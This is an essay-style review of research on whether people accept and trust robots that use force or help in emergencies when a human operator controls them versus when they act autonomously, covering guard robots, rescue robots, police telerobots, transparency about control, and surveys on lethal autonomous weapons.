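Shiomi and colleagues (2025) later studied teleoperated and autonomous defence in Japan and the United States to compare views on who should control the robot. The earlier survey is a poor guide to whether the two countries also differ on this question, because a Japanese participant who prefers a man to a humanoid robot might want a person physically present, a person making the decision, or both. A teleoperated robot meets only the second preference.

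These experiments compare the two extremes of control. None tests a defender with a human in or on the loop, but Cooney and colleagues expect early robots to need human involvement. They suggest adapting the six-level scale for self-driving cars, which runs from no automation to full automation, and starting near the bottom.

The paper ends with a story, set in 2044, that combines autonomous and human control. A man with a knife grabs a woman outside her building, and the building's robot caretaker decides by itself to push him back and hold him. Once the immediate danger has passed, the police take control of the robot remotely while the woman escapes indoors. We can't work out how acceptable this combination would be by averaging people's ratings of a teleoperated and an autonomous robot, because its acceptability depends on why they prefer the teleoperated one.

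### Why people might prefer an operator

One possible reason is that an operator watching the robot's video might realise that the apparent attacker is a plain-clothes police officer making an arrest, or that two teenagers are only play-fighting. Another is that people want someone to blame if the robot hurts the wrong person. They may also assume that a human operator is more skilful, and so more likely to hit the attacker and miss the victim.

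Telling viewers that a robot is teleoperated changes all of these at once. Researchers could separate them by adding information to the videos, as in the table below. Each cell shows what should happen to the preference for teleoperation if the column's reason were the only one.

| Information given to viewers | Operator's judgement | Someone to blame | Greater skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots are equally good at pushing the person they aim at | Preference remains | Preference remains | Preference disappears |
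| A named police chief will answer in court for whatever the autonomous robot does | Preference remains | Preference disappears | Preference remains |
| The operator must follow a fixed rule about whom to push and when | Preference disappears | Preference remains | Preference remains |

People probably have several reasons for their preference, so it would be more likely to shrink than to disappear. Designers could still use the size of each change. If judgement matters most, a robot that asks for approval might satisfy people almost as well as one that an operator steers. If people want someone to blame, a clear rule about responsibility might do more than letting an operator steer. People who care mainly about how skilfully the robot pushes would have no reason to want an approver, who wouldn't improve that skill.

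Cooney and colleagues review studies from other settings that offer some hints. In one, people said they felt more secure with a teleoperated robot even though they recognised that machines can make fewer errors, and some mentioned a fear of new technology. A belief that human operators are more skilled is therefore unlikely to fully explain their preference. In another, people were less willing to accept advice from a robot that seemed autonomous and put more effort into explaining things to it, which suggests that they doubted its understanding.

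Cooney and colleagues, however, cite two studies in which children and university students considered a robot less intelligent once they knew that a person was controlling it. This reaction is sensible, because the robot deserves no credit for what a person makes it say. A robot could therefore become more acceptable as a defender even as people rate it less intelligent. None of these studies involved an attack, so they can suggest explanations for Duarte and colleagues' result but can't show which is correct.

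### What the videos leave out

Viewers of the animations know who the attacker is, and the two-country survey described the defender as coming to the aid of the person under attack. A real robot would have to work this out for itself, and Cooney and colleagues list jokes, sketches and play-fighting among the things it might mistake for violence. Viewers' acceptance of a robot's push when they can see that it  chose the right person therefore doesn't show whether they would trust it to identify an attacker.

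Videos also make teleoperation look easier than it is. In the survey, the episode took eight seconds from attack to rescue. An operator who needed ten seconds to notice an alarm, look at the screen and understand the scene would miss it. An autonomous robot might do better, or push the wrong person sooner. Viewers can weigh these risks only if the researchers show them.

Robots in the field have been far less dependable than animated ones. Cooney and colleagues describe a trial emergency in which rescue workers usually needed two people for each teleoperated robot and still had collisions and trouble communicating. The French army and American police reported short battery life, poor video and robots that fell down stairs. In 2019 a woman pressed the emergency button on a security robot to report a fight, but the button was not connected to the police department.

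Taking part in an experiment may also affect people's answers. Cooney and colleagues warn that some participants may have given the answer they thought was socially acceptable. A person who watches several versions of the same attack can easily guess what the researchers are comparing, and may express a preference that would never have occurred to her outside the experiment. Researchers could reduce this problem by showing each person only one version, but they would need more participants to detect the same difference.

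Real victims have concerns that spectators don't. Cooney and colleagues point out that someone suffering domestic violence may reject help because she fears what her attacker will do later. She may care most about what happens after the robot leaves, which an eight-second video doesn't show.

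## Competence, reliability and benevolence under different kinds of control

If people prefer a human operator because they expect better aim, telling them that a robot has one should raise its competence ratings. If they expect the operator to care more about the victim, its benevolence ratings should rise instead. Few researchers have tested this with robots that use force. Most keep the robot autonomous and vary something else, such as how well it works or its stated purpose. Their results still show what affects each rating, and so where an operator could plausibly make a difference.

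### A robot guard

Joseph Lyons, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and various colleagues have run several experiments on an autonomous guard robot. *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-minute video in which the robot checks badges at the entrance to a secure area. It lets two men through and turns a third away. He looks confused and walks up to the robot, which gives him a final warning. He comes closer and tries to scan his badge again. The robot fires an intense strobe light at him, and he covers his eyes and retreats. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault.

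In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 people watched a video of this kind. Each participant saw one of eight combinations of two levels of reliability and four statements of the robot's "social intent", or what it was supposed to be trying to do for the people around it. Reliability affected both people's trust in the robot and how trustworthy they thought it was, whereas stated intent affected only perceived trustworthiness. Good intentions seem to have improved people's opinion of the robot without making them more willing to rely on it.

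Reliability in this experiment concerned the robot's decisions rather than its hardware. It therefore overlaps with competence, because a robot guard that turns away the wrong visitor lacks the skill its task requires. The robot was autonomous in all eight versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would be more forgiving if a human guard had made the same decision remotely.

Gallimore and colleagues used their video to compare men and women. They recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 63% of them men, and obtained these average ratings:

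| Rating | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.89 | 3.39 |
| Ability | 4.73 | 4.30 |
| Benevolence | 3.11 | 2.62 |
| Integrity | 4.18 | 3.99 |

Women gave significantly higher ratings for everything except integrity, but gender accounted for only about 2% or 3% of the variation. Gallimore and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that women may have seen the robot as an impartial guard, or that men may have felt more at risk because all three visitors were men.

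The gap between the robot's ability and benevolence ratings is much larger than the gap between men's and women's ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, both men and women rated its ability above the midpoint and its benevolence more than one and a half points lower. They considered it fairly capable but not very caring toward the people it was guarding against. An operator would therefore seem to have more room to raise the benevolence rating than the ability rating. However, nobody rated a human guard doing the same thing, and a human who dazzled a confused visitor might also have received a low benevolence rating.

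### What mine rescuers want from a robot

People who might have to send a robot into a real emergency place more weight on its record. For *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* (2026), Bakzadeh, Alhaj-Bedar and colleagues interviewed ten mine-rescue specialists for about an hour each. Seven had worked in at least one real mine emergency. One specialist distrusted anything electronic and would not accept a system that failed even 1% of the time.

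Even a low error rate can be a serious concern over a whole mission. Suppose a robot takes 50 gas readings, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one wrong reading is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, and a rescue team that relies on it may walk into poisonous air. But the team also needs to compare the robot with the alternative, which may be sending in a person with a hand-held detector.

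The rescuers' caution also follows earlier robot failures, which Bakzadeh and colleagues describe. Human control did not make the Wolverine robot reliable. At the Sago Mine disaster in 2006, it lost power within 40 feet after its tether became entangled. A single operator also could not steer it and keep track of its location at the same time. At Crandall Canyon in 2007, dust interfered with another robot's sensors.

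The rescuers nevertheless wanted to stay in charge. One described what he would accept from a robot as "data—yes, decision-making—no", and another wanted to control its actions "unless I'm desperate". But they were willing to delegate some decisions. One wanted the robot to turn back immediately, without having to ask anyone, if it found a fire, an explosive or a person. Another said no one would need to verify the robot's work once it had a successful history.

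Rescuers' demand for control seems to be separate from their demand for reliability. A rescuer who has found a robot reliable may stop checking its gas readings and still refuse to let it decide whether his team goes further in. The interviews are poor evidence of how many rescuers think this way, since there were only ten participants and most joined on the recommendation of others. Bakzadeh and colleagues also assumed that rescue personnel would keep command of the robot, so they didn't ask for a neutral comparison of human and autonomous control.

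### Intentions matter more when the robot has discretion

In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) came closer to varying control. They described a security robot to 340 people, changing both its stated intent and how much authority it had to make decisions. People trusted the robot more when its stated intent was benevolent than when it was self-protective. Intent and authority interacted in several results, so Lyons and colleagues concluded that intent may matter most when the robot has discretion over how to carry it out.

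An invented example shows why this matters for human control. Suppose people rate the robot's benevolence from 1 to 7 as follows:

| Stated intent | Robot follows fixed orders | Robot decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| To protect visitors | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| To protect itself | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The robot's intent changes its rating by 2 points when it has discretion and by only 0.4 when it doesn't. Removing discretion raises the self-protective robot's rating from 3.0 to 3.8 but lowers the benevolent robot's from 5.0 to 4.2. If real ratings followed this pattern, tighter control would reassure people about a robot whose motives they suspected and somewhat reduce their goodwill toward one they believed was kind. Other patterns are possible, because this kind of interaction requires only that intent make a bigger difference when the robot has discretion.

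It makes sense that people would care less about a robot's motives when it can't act on them. If a robot is only allowed to sound an alarm, it matters little to a visitor whether its makers wanted it to protect him or itself. He has good reason to ask which it will put first if it can choose between an alarm and a strobe light.

A teleoperated robot differs even from a robot with little authority, because people's ratings of its benevolence may reflect their view of the operator. A parent who sees the pilot of a school drone as a protector might rate the drone as more benevolent than an autonomous one, while someone the police have mistreated might rate a piloted police drone as less benevolent than an autonomous one. Lyons and colleagues varied the robot's intent, and an equivalent experiment on human control would need to vary what people believed about the operator.

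Whether people think a machine has intentions depends on how they see it. Atkinson (2015), in *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems*, a report for the US Air Force, treats benevolence as a set of connected beliefs and argues that seeing the machine as an agent, or as somehow alive, is important to those beliefs. He also found that what people said in general about which qualities mattered to them was a poor predictor of whether they would delegate a task to a machine. What mattered depended on their personality and on the situation, including the risks. Atkinson designed a simulated urban rescue to find out when people would think about a robot's benevolence, but the project ended before he completed the trials.

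A robot's appearance and manner can also change trust, even if its skill and controller stay the same. *Robot Peacekeepers*, published by HDIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, describes three years of experiments in a virtual market. Participants from the United States, China, Japan and, in the first year, Israel shopped at 18 stalls. An armed robot then stopped them and demanded a personal item. They trusted a humanlike robot more than a mechanical-looking one, and a robot with pepper spray more than one with a taser. They also took longer to decide whether to obey the robot with pepper spray, so hesitation did not simply indicate distrust. The researchers did not vary who controlled the robots, and participants risked losing only virtual belongings.

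### Errors and choices

Emergency robots will sometimes put people in danger because they fail to detect something, and sometimes because they prioritize another goal. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared these two causes in a computer game. Forty-four students, mostly Dutch, each played two missions, scouting for enemy troops with a partner who led the way and could detect explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the other half.

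The partner first led the student safely past an explosive. Later in the mission, another went off a few metres ahead, startling the student but doing no harm. The partner then gave one of two explanations. In the error version, it admitted that it had given bad advice because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the choice version, it said it had picked the quickest route because they were losing time. The students rated the partner from 1 to 5 after the safe start, after the explosion and after the explanation.

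| Explanation | Quality | Safe start | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered the partner's perceived ability most. Learning that it resulted from an error completely restored perceived benevolence and partly restored perceived ability, even though the partner had just admitted to poor detection. Learning that it resulted from a choice also partly restored perceived ability, but perceived benevolence fell further and perceived integrity hardly changed.

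An error by the partner shows a limit in its ability, which better equipment might remove. Some students even judged the partner separately from its sensor, including students with the robot partner, whose sensor was part of its body. But if the partner chose to put something else ahead of a student's safety, the student has no reason to think it will put his safety first next time. He may still consider it good at finding a route but not want to follow it.

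The two explanations also differed in that only the error version admitted failure, which Kox and colleagues acknowledge may have worked as an apology. A partner who said "I chose the wrong route and should have put your safety first" might have recovered more goodwill. The students had also been told to search "as thoroughly and quickly as possible", so a partner who chose speed was pursuing one of their assigned goals. They still rated it lower, which suggests that people may resent a sacrifice of their safety even when it serves the mission.

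Kox and colleagues found no significant difference between the human and the robot. They had expected one, because earlier research suggested that people forgive humans more readily for errors and machines for choices. With only 22 students in each group, they could easily have missed a difference of half a point on a single rating. Both partners were also on-screen characters controlled by an experimenter in the next room. The students with the human partner had met this person, while the others believed that their robot was autonomous. The experiment is therefore some evidence that an unwelcome choice damages trust in a human decision-maker too, but weak evidence that the damage is equal.

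Students liked the partner less after a choice than after an error, but their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly between the two cases, so lower benevolence ratings did not clearly lead them to reject it.

### Does greater autonomy raise trust?

Some researchers believe that autonomy makes people trust robots more. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, credit this finding to *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011). The meta-analysis combined results from 10 papers that measured correlations with trust and 11 that reported experiments.

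| Factor | Correlation with trust | Experimental effect |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as its reliability | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Robot's attributes, such as its personality | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Environment, including the task and the team | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Characteristics of the human | 0.09 | −0.02 |

The experimental effect is the difference between two groups' average trust, measured in standard deviations, so 0.71 is fairly large. Performance ranks highest in both columns, although its experimental figure rests on only two studies. Hancock and colleagues give no separate estimate for autonomy. Their results support the claim that people trust robots that work well, which would favour autonomy only if a robot worked better without an operator. A later update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, found significant influences on trust in all three categories: the human, the robot and the context.

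Fallahi and colleagues also report that *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) found that trust falls when robots do essential tasks without supervision. If so, people might welcome autonomy when little is at stake and reject it when a mistake could kill someone. That would explain how people could generally like autonomy but prefer teleoperated robots in Duarte and colleagues' videos of attacks. But Fallahi and colleagues attribute more to the 2011 meta-analysis than its estimates support, so their account of the 2016 one deserves some caution.

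Many of the studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled involved robots in low-stakes roles, such as social robots in the home or robots that gave older people health advice. Almost all measured trust once, by asking people about it after a single interaction.

Fallahi and colleagues tested low-stakes autonomy more directly in their own experiment. They invited 33 people to a house where Pepper, a humanoid robot, asked them to show identification, feed an absent friend's cat, solve a sudoku and dance. They told 16 people that Pepper was autonomous and 17 that a person controlled it, but a person controlled it in both cases. The "autonomous" robot had higher average scores on all four trust scales they reported, but only the difference in sincerity was statistically significant (6.36 against 5.16). The differences in reliability (5.62 against 5.13) and capability (5.85 against 5.10) could easily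 be due to chance. They reported no separate score for benevolence.

Even the result for sincerity is uncertain. Its p-value of 0.038 would not pass the usual correction for testing four scales at once. An experimenter also came in before every task to adjust the "remotely controlled" robot and announce that it was ready, which may have made it look like a puppet or a machine in need of repair. The two groups behaved similarly. In total, 24 of the 33 participants filled the cat's bowl, even though the bottle Pepper endorsed was labelled as diluted cleaning solution.

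The low-stakes study therefore shows at most a small preference for autonomy, and stakes are only one of many differences between Pepper and a robot that pushes an attacker. Participants in the Pepper study met the robot in person and rated its qualities. Those in the other study watched the attacks on video and rated whether the defender's actions were acceptable. Pepper also used no force. Any of these differences could produce a preference for autonomy in one study and for teleoperation in the other.

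The guard-robot experiments are also evidence against a simple rule that people want less autonomy as the stakes rise. Gallimore and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they would like a robot like the autonomous one in the video to be used in different places. The average was 3.46 for a military installation and 3.24 for a forward operating base, but only 2.40 for a hospital and 2.00 for the home. People most wanted the robot at military bases, even though mistakes there can be deadly. They may have been thinking about who would encounter it, since most could expect to visit a hospital and few would approach a forward base. They may also have thought that armed guards of any kind belong at a base but not in a home.

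A better test would vary stakes and control in the same experiment. A rescue robot could bring a trapped man either a blanket or a tourniquet, with or without an operator, and make the same mistake in each case. Stakes would be a good explanation if people preferred the operator only for the tourniquet, but not if they preferred the operator equally for both.

A robot's performance can decide whether people trust it, even when lives are at stake. Hancock and colleagues describe a combat robot called SWORD that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. By contrast, a bomb-disposal unit thought so highly of its robot, Sgt. Talon, that it gave the robot promotions and Purple Hearts, the medal for wounded American soldiers.

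### What an operator can change

Human control seems less likely to improve perceived reliability than perceived competence or benevolence. If a rescue robot's jack slips one time in 20, it will slip as often with a fire officer at the controls. She can stop the lift sooner or send for another robot, which makes the operation more dependable, but people who see the jack slip have little reason to rate the robot as more reliable. She also depends on a radio link or cable, which can fail, and she may be tired. An autonomous robot that works every time should seem more reliable than a teleoperated one that doesn't.

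Whether an operator or the software is more competent depends on the skill the task needs. An operator may be better at recognising a plain-clothes police officer but worse at holding a drone steady in a narrow corridor. People may credit a robot with its pilot's skill before they have seen either perform. Once they know how often human-controlled and autonomous robots hit the right person, the type of control should affect their judgement less. Ullman and Malle found earlier that people barely changed their ratings of an airport robot when it needed a supervisor's prompt, which suggests that a human's presence alone does little for perceived competence.

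Perceived benevolence is more open to change, because an operator changes whose intentions people are judging. The guard robot's low scores leave plenty of room for improvement, and the decision-authority experiment gives reason to expect that limiting a robot's discretion would matter. But the effect would depend on what people think of the operator and the organisation behind him, and could be negative. Any improvement might also disappear when the operator faces a hard choice. Parents may think a school drone is kinder because a pilot flies it, but change their minds if he leaves a bleeding pupil to go after the gunman. Even if he is right to do so, the pupil's parents might conclude that he did not care about her.

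## Transparency about who is in control

People can take an operator's skill or kindness into account only if they know there is an operator. Someone who meets a robot in the street usually can't see its operator, and a robot that a person steers may look exactly like one that acts alone.

Robots already approach strangers in public places. *Comply or resist?*, a paper on service robots in law enforcement, describes several in Singapore. A robot dog played coronavirus messages in parks to keep people apart, another robot warned people at a reservoir not to loiter or gather, and two patrol robots called Xavier helped enforce pandemic rules. People stopped by a police robot searching for a gunman would have a more urgent need to know who was controlling it.

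### Four things a bystander may want to know

Suppose a caller reports a rifle in a shopping street, and a police robot armed with pepper spray stops in front of a woman with a long umbrella in her bag. She may want to know what the robot is doing, why, how sure it is, and whether a person is deciding what happens to her. The robot could answer any one of these questions without answering the other three.

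| Message from the robot | What she learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "This robot is filming you. Stand still." | What it is doing | Why it stopped her, how good the evidence is, and who will let her go |
| "A caller reported a rifle." | Why it is there | Whether it will spray her, whether it takes her for the suspect, and whether anyone is watching |
| "Probability 65%." | How sure it is | What the number refers to, what will follow from it, and who decides |
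| "Officer Reyes is deciding." | Who is deciding | What he is deciding, why, and on what evidence |

How sure the robot should be depends on the situation as well as on its detector. Suppose the software flags 90% of people who have a gun and 1% of people who don't. If 10 people in 10,000 carry a gun on an ordinary day, it will flag 9 of them and about 100 others, so a flagged person has about an 8% chance of being armed. If the police know that one gunman is among 50 people in the street, a flagged person's chance of being armed is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.49), or about 65%. The detector classifies about 99% of people correctly in both cases, but a robot that announced "99% accurate" would mislead anyone who took this as the chance that the woman had a gun.

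"A human is in control" is also too vague. Reyes may be steering the robot, approving its proposals, or watching it along with six others and ready to press a stop button. She mainly needs to know who decides about the spray.

### What an operator can explain

A human controller has an advantage in transparency after the event, because people can ask him for his reasons. A judge can ask Reyes what he saw and whether he considered that the object might be an umbrella. The judge can also ask questions that nobody thought of when they designed the robot's records. Reyes can answer them, though his answers may be mistaken or self-serving.

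They come too late to help the woman in the street. If a robot is silent, she learns equally little from it whether or not it has an operator. She would learn more from an officer on foot, because she could see the officer's face and hands.

Reyes may also not know why the robot stopped her. If the software draws a red box around her bag, he can explain why he believed the software, but not why it drew the box. The umbrella's shape may have triggered it, or the way she was carrying the bag, or a chance pattern in its training images. Adding a human approver therefore adds a second decision that needs explaining without making the first any clearer.

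### Explanations, results and trust

Designers can program a robot to explain its decisions immediately. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects trust. Eighty-two people, mostly students, each followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission to meet a supply helicopter, counting possible bombs on the way. In a training run, the robot took the planned route over a bridge. In the main mission, it left that route at a point where participants couldn't see the river. Half the participants heard regular spoken updates, including "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." The other half heard none. The detour then either got the team to the helicopter two minutes early or led into quicksand, causing the mission to fail.

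Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. When the robots left the route, the silent robot's rating fell while that of the robot that explained itself held steady, leaving a gap of 1.2 points. The gap was still 0.8 points at the end, but by then the detour's outcome mattered more. Robots whose detour had succeeded scored 1.6 points higher than those whose detour had failed. After a failure, ratings fell by about the same amount with or without an explanation.

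In the failed missions, the robot's explanation was wrong because the riverbed had not fully dried. Participants had no way of knowing this, and until the quicksand appeared, they trusted the robots that would fail about as much as those that would succeed. The explanation raised trust but didn't help participants judge when to trust the robot. It gave the robot's reason without saying how confident the robot was. A robot that said the river had "probably" dried up might have prepared people better, though Kox and colleagues didn't test this.

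The explanation had no clear effect on perceived benevolence. Benevolence ratings were higher in the successful group before anyone knew the result, presumably by chance, so the study is weak evidence of how success affects these ratings.

The updates made no difference to trust in the training run, when the robot did what everyone expected. Kox and colleagues suggest that the participants already knew enough from seeing a map and a video of the route, and that briefing people in advance reduces how much a robot has to tell them during the action. The training result also makes it less likely that people simply preferred a robot with a voice. The updates did not make the work feel harder or the counting worse. But these participants had been briefed and shared the robot's goal, unlike the woman with the umbrella.

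People's trust in a robot may depend less on the kind of reason it gives than on whether its conclusion fits what they can see. In another simulation, 118 psychology students played soldiers scouting a convoy's route with a robot partner. At each of 24 street scenes, the robot judged the place safe or threatening and explained why in a text message. Half of the students received physical evidence, such as an X-ray image of a weapon, and the other half received psychological evidence, such as signs of stress in people's faces. The two groups trusted the robot about equally. Both trusted it far more when its judgement matched visible signs of danger, such as broken windows and angry gestures (about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5), than when it conflicted with them (about 2.5).

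Students trusted the robot more when it gave physical grounds for calling a calm scene threatening. This result comes from a single scene, in which one group read about an X-ray of a weapon and the other about agitated speech that they couldn't hear. Every student received some explanation and none learned whether the robot was right, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations help people trust the robot's correct judgements.

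The woman in the street has better evidence than the robot or Reyes about what is in her bag. If she learns that it looked like a rifle, she can say that it is an umbrella, but this helps her only if someone is listening.

### A police robot with an officer on the screen

Showing the operator's face on the robot is one way to let people know that someone is listening. The University of Alabama's *Mitigating Risks in Future Police Work through Social Telerobotic* explains that a team of researchers wanted to build such a robot because much police work depends on empathy and trust between people, and tools that keep officers at a safe distance create a sense of isolation that harms communication. *Analyzing Human-Robot Trust in Police Work Using a Teleoperated Communicative Robot*, by Bordbar, Salehzadeh and colleagues, describes the prototype, a small wheeled robot with an arm, a touchscreen,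 and two-way sound and video. An officer drove it with a games controller.

They trained 54 officers from four agencies in Alabama to use it, and 37 provided usable data. On average, these officers rated their trust in the robot at 5.43 out of 7. Their negative attitudes toward the social influence of robots fell from 4.11 to 3.78, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The officers tried only this robot, so the trial can't show whether they trusted it because of the screen. When asked what mattered in a police robot's design, 67% rated battery life very important, while 43% said a humanlike appearance was not important.

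The officers controlled the robot themselves, so they knew who was in control. They rated such things as the dependability of the robot and its controls, but a civilian facing the screen might care more about whether the officer could see her properly or was recording her. Bordbar and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to the public. SRI's *Mitigating Risks in Future Police Work through Social Telerobotic Communication* (2022) still listed community feedback as a next step.

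In *Exploring Law Enforcement Officers' Expectations and Attitudes about Communication Robots*, however, Fan, Korivand and colleagues (2024), whose team overlaps with the first, found general scepticism and low trust among officers. They collected questionnaires from 37 officers and held focus groups with 14. The two findings may not conflict, since officers can trust a prototype they have just driven and still doubt that such robots have a future in police work.

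If the woman saw a face on the screen, she would know that a person was present, but not what he controlled. Reyes could be talking to her kindly while the software decides whether to spray.

### Revealing a hidden operator

People who are told that a robot has a human operator may not believe it. In *Questioning Wizard of Oz*, Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (2022) asked 29 adults at a Swiss university to play Connect 4, a game of lining up four tokens, against a computer while a small humanoid robot suggested moves. A person in a booth behind the player always controlled the robot, although software chose the moves it suggested. Before the game, the robot told 11 players that a human was controlling it, told 9 that it was fully autonomous, and told the other 9 nothing about control. Afterwards, the players reported what they believed.

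| What the robot said | Believed a person controlled it | Believed it was autonomous | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human was controlling it | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It was fully autonomous | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing about control | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Only 3 of the 11 players who were told the truth believed it at the end. The groups were too small for precise percentages, but the announcement clearly wasn't enough to convince everyone. Some players may have believed the announcement at first and changed their minds as they played.

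The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted or liked the robot, or in how intelligent they thought it was. In the second round, which the researchers had rigged so that players lost, those with the supposedly autonomous robot followed its advice less than those who had heard nothing about control. In the third round, those who had heard about the operator followed the advice less than that group did. Both differences were at the edge of statistical significance, and Nasir and colleagues made many comparisons, so either could be due to chance. When the robot later asked players to prove that they were human, they put more effort into answering a robot that claimed to be autonomous.

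The finding about disbelief probably carries over better to emergencies than the finding about trust. People have as much reason to doubt a police robot's announcement as a game robot's, and a frightened person may not take it in at all. The lack of a significant difference in trust is much weaker evidence, because with about ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a large effect. Nobody had much reason to care who chose a bad move in Connect 4, either. The woman might care a great deal, because she can plead with an officer but may see no point in pleading with software.

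These players also heard about the operator before anything had gone wrong. Suppose a family learned months later that an officer had watched through a supposedly autonomous robot's camera as their son bled. They would discover both the operator and the deception, and the players' reactions in a friendly board game do not show how the family would react. Learning that no one was controlling a robot the police had described as human-operated could be just as damaging.

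### What to signal at once and what to record

People ordinarily speak at about 150 words a minute, so a robot can say roughly 12 words in five seconds. "Police robot. Officer listening. Put the bag down and step back" is 11 words. The woman would learn that the police sent the robot, that a person can hear her, and what to do, but there would be no time to explain why. Once she has stopped, the robot could give the reason and show text on a screen for people who can't hear or don't understand the language.

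Telling people what a robot will do next should take priority over explaining why, because people may defend themselves against a robot they misread, such as one that rolls toward them in silence. A paper on robots and self-defence law, summarised in the National Science Foundation's public repository, argues that in the United States perceiving a physical threat is enough to justify force against a robot, even if the robot is harmless.

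A coloured light could show the officer's role faster than speech, with one colour for "an officer decides", another for "an officer can stop this robot" and a third for "no officer is connected". The light would have to change automatically when the radio link failed, and the public would have to learn the colours beforehand. It would also show a gunman who had jammed the link that he had succeeded.

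In five seconds, the woman can do little with a probability of 65%, but Reyes needs it on his screen and investigators need it later. The table divides the information by when people can use it. This division is an untested proposal based on the time available.

| Question | In advance | Within seconds | In the robot's log | In a public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | What it carries and what its lights mean | An instruction, and a warning before any force | Video, movements and the time of each action | How often robots used force |
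| Why? | When the police may send a robot | One short reason, if there is time | Sensor data and what the software flagged | Which reasons led to mistaken stops |
| How sure is it? | Error rates from tests | Usually nothing | The probability on the officer's screen | How often flagged people were really armed |
| Who is deciding? | Which decisions the police reserve for a person | A light or a few words | Each change of control, and who approved what | How often officers rejected the robot's proposals |

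No one can tell from the log of a single encounter whether the robot's confidence was justified. If robots assigned a 65% probability of being armed to each of 200 people over a year, about 130 of them should have been armed. If only 40 were, officers who relied on that figure would have been misled, but no one would know without comparing all 200 cases. A police force that keeps its logs to itself could choose which cases to reveal, so an outside body would need access to the logs.

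Logs can also show whether the signals at the scene were true. Suppose the light indicated to the woman that an officer was deciding, but the log shows that Reyes approved the spray 0.4 seconds after the request reached his screen, which gave him no time to look at the umbrella.

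## Public support for lethal force under human and machine control

A light that shows whether a human or a machine is deciding matters to the public only if people care which it is. The most direct evidence that they do comes from surveys in which researchers describe a military weapon under human or machine control and ask whether using it is acceptable. This evidence applies only partly to emergency robots, because the targets in these surveys are usually enemy fighters in another country, whereas a police robot might fire at someone in the respondent's own community.

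### Soldiers, controlled robots and autonomous robots

Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, funded by the US Army Research Office, was an early attempt to measure public attitudes toward lethal force by humans and robots. Its online survey, which closed in October 2007, asked about a human soldier, a robot that acts as an extension of the soldier controlling it, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including whether to kill.

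Of the 430 people who gave usable answers, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking. Some had more than one kind of experience. Moshkina and Arkin treated the 116 with none of this experience as the general public. The table shows the percentage of respondents who found each fighter acceptable in situations that involve taking human life, averaged over open warfare and covert operations at home and abroad.

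| Group | Soldier | Robot as extension | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roboticists | 65 | 54 | 31 |
| Military | 79 | 70 | 44 |
| Policymakers | 81 | 71 | 45 |
| General public | 64 | 49 | 25 |
| Everyone | 68 | 56 | 33 |

All four groups ranked the three cases in the same order. Overall, acceptance fell by 12 percentage points when a robot controlled by the soldier replaced him, and by another 23 when the robot made the decision itself. These people apparently cared more about who makes the decision than about whether a person is physically present. The Japanese and American ratings of robot defenders did not separate these two factors.

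The pattern was different for crowd control, the military role in the survey that most resembles policing. Acceptance fell 24 points, from 78% to 54%, when the soldier was replaced by a robot he controlled remotely, and another 24 points, to 30%, when the robot was autonomous. For reconnaissance, where a robot mostly watches, the figures were 91%, 93% and 85%. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that robots are less acceptable where they might use force on people who aren't combatants. A police force therefore can't assume that a remote operator will make an armed robot as acceptable as an officer.

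About 59% of participants agreed that a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order from a human. Refusing an order to kill leaves the target alive, at least for the moment, which may be why people who didn't want a robot to decide to kill could still accept this.

The percentages are poor estimates of public opinion. Moshkina and Arkin recruited people through magazines, internet groups, conferences and talks, so most participants were people interested in the subject. Another 87 people didn't finish, and 43% of them stopped when the questions about acceptable uses began. Moshkina and Arkin think the subject made them uncomfortable. If so, the results leave out some of the strongest opponents of lethal robots. The ranking of the three fighters is more believable, because the same people rated all three and half saw them in reverse order. However, like the viewers of the robot-defender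 videos, participants could guess what the researchers were comparing.

### How firm is the opposition?

Later polls reached far more people but usually asked only about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the polling company Ipsos described weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones, and asked 18,795 people how they felt about their use in war. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that 61% were opposed overall and 22% were in favour. Americans opposed the weapons by 52% to 24%, Indians favoured them by 50% to 37%, and Israelis split evenly at 41% each.

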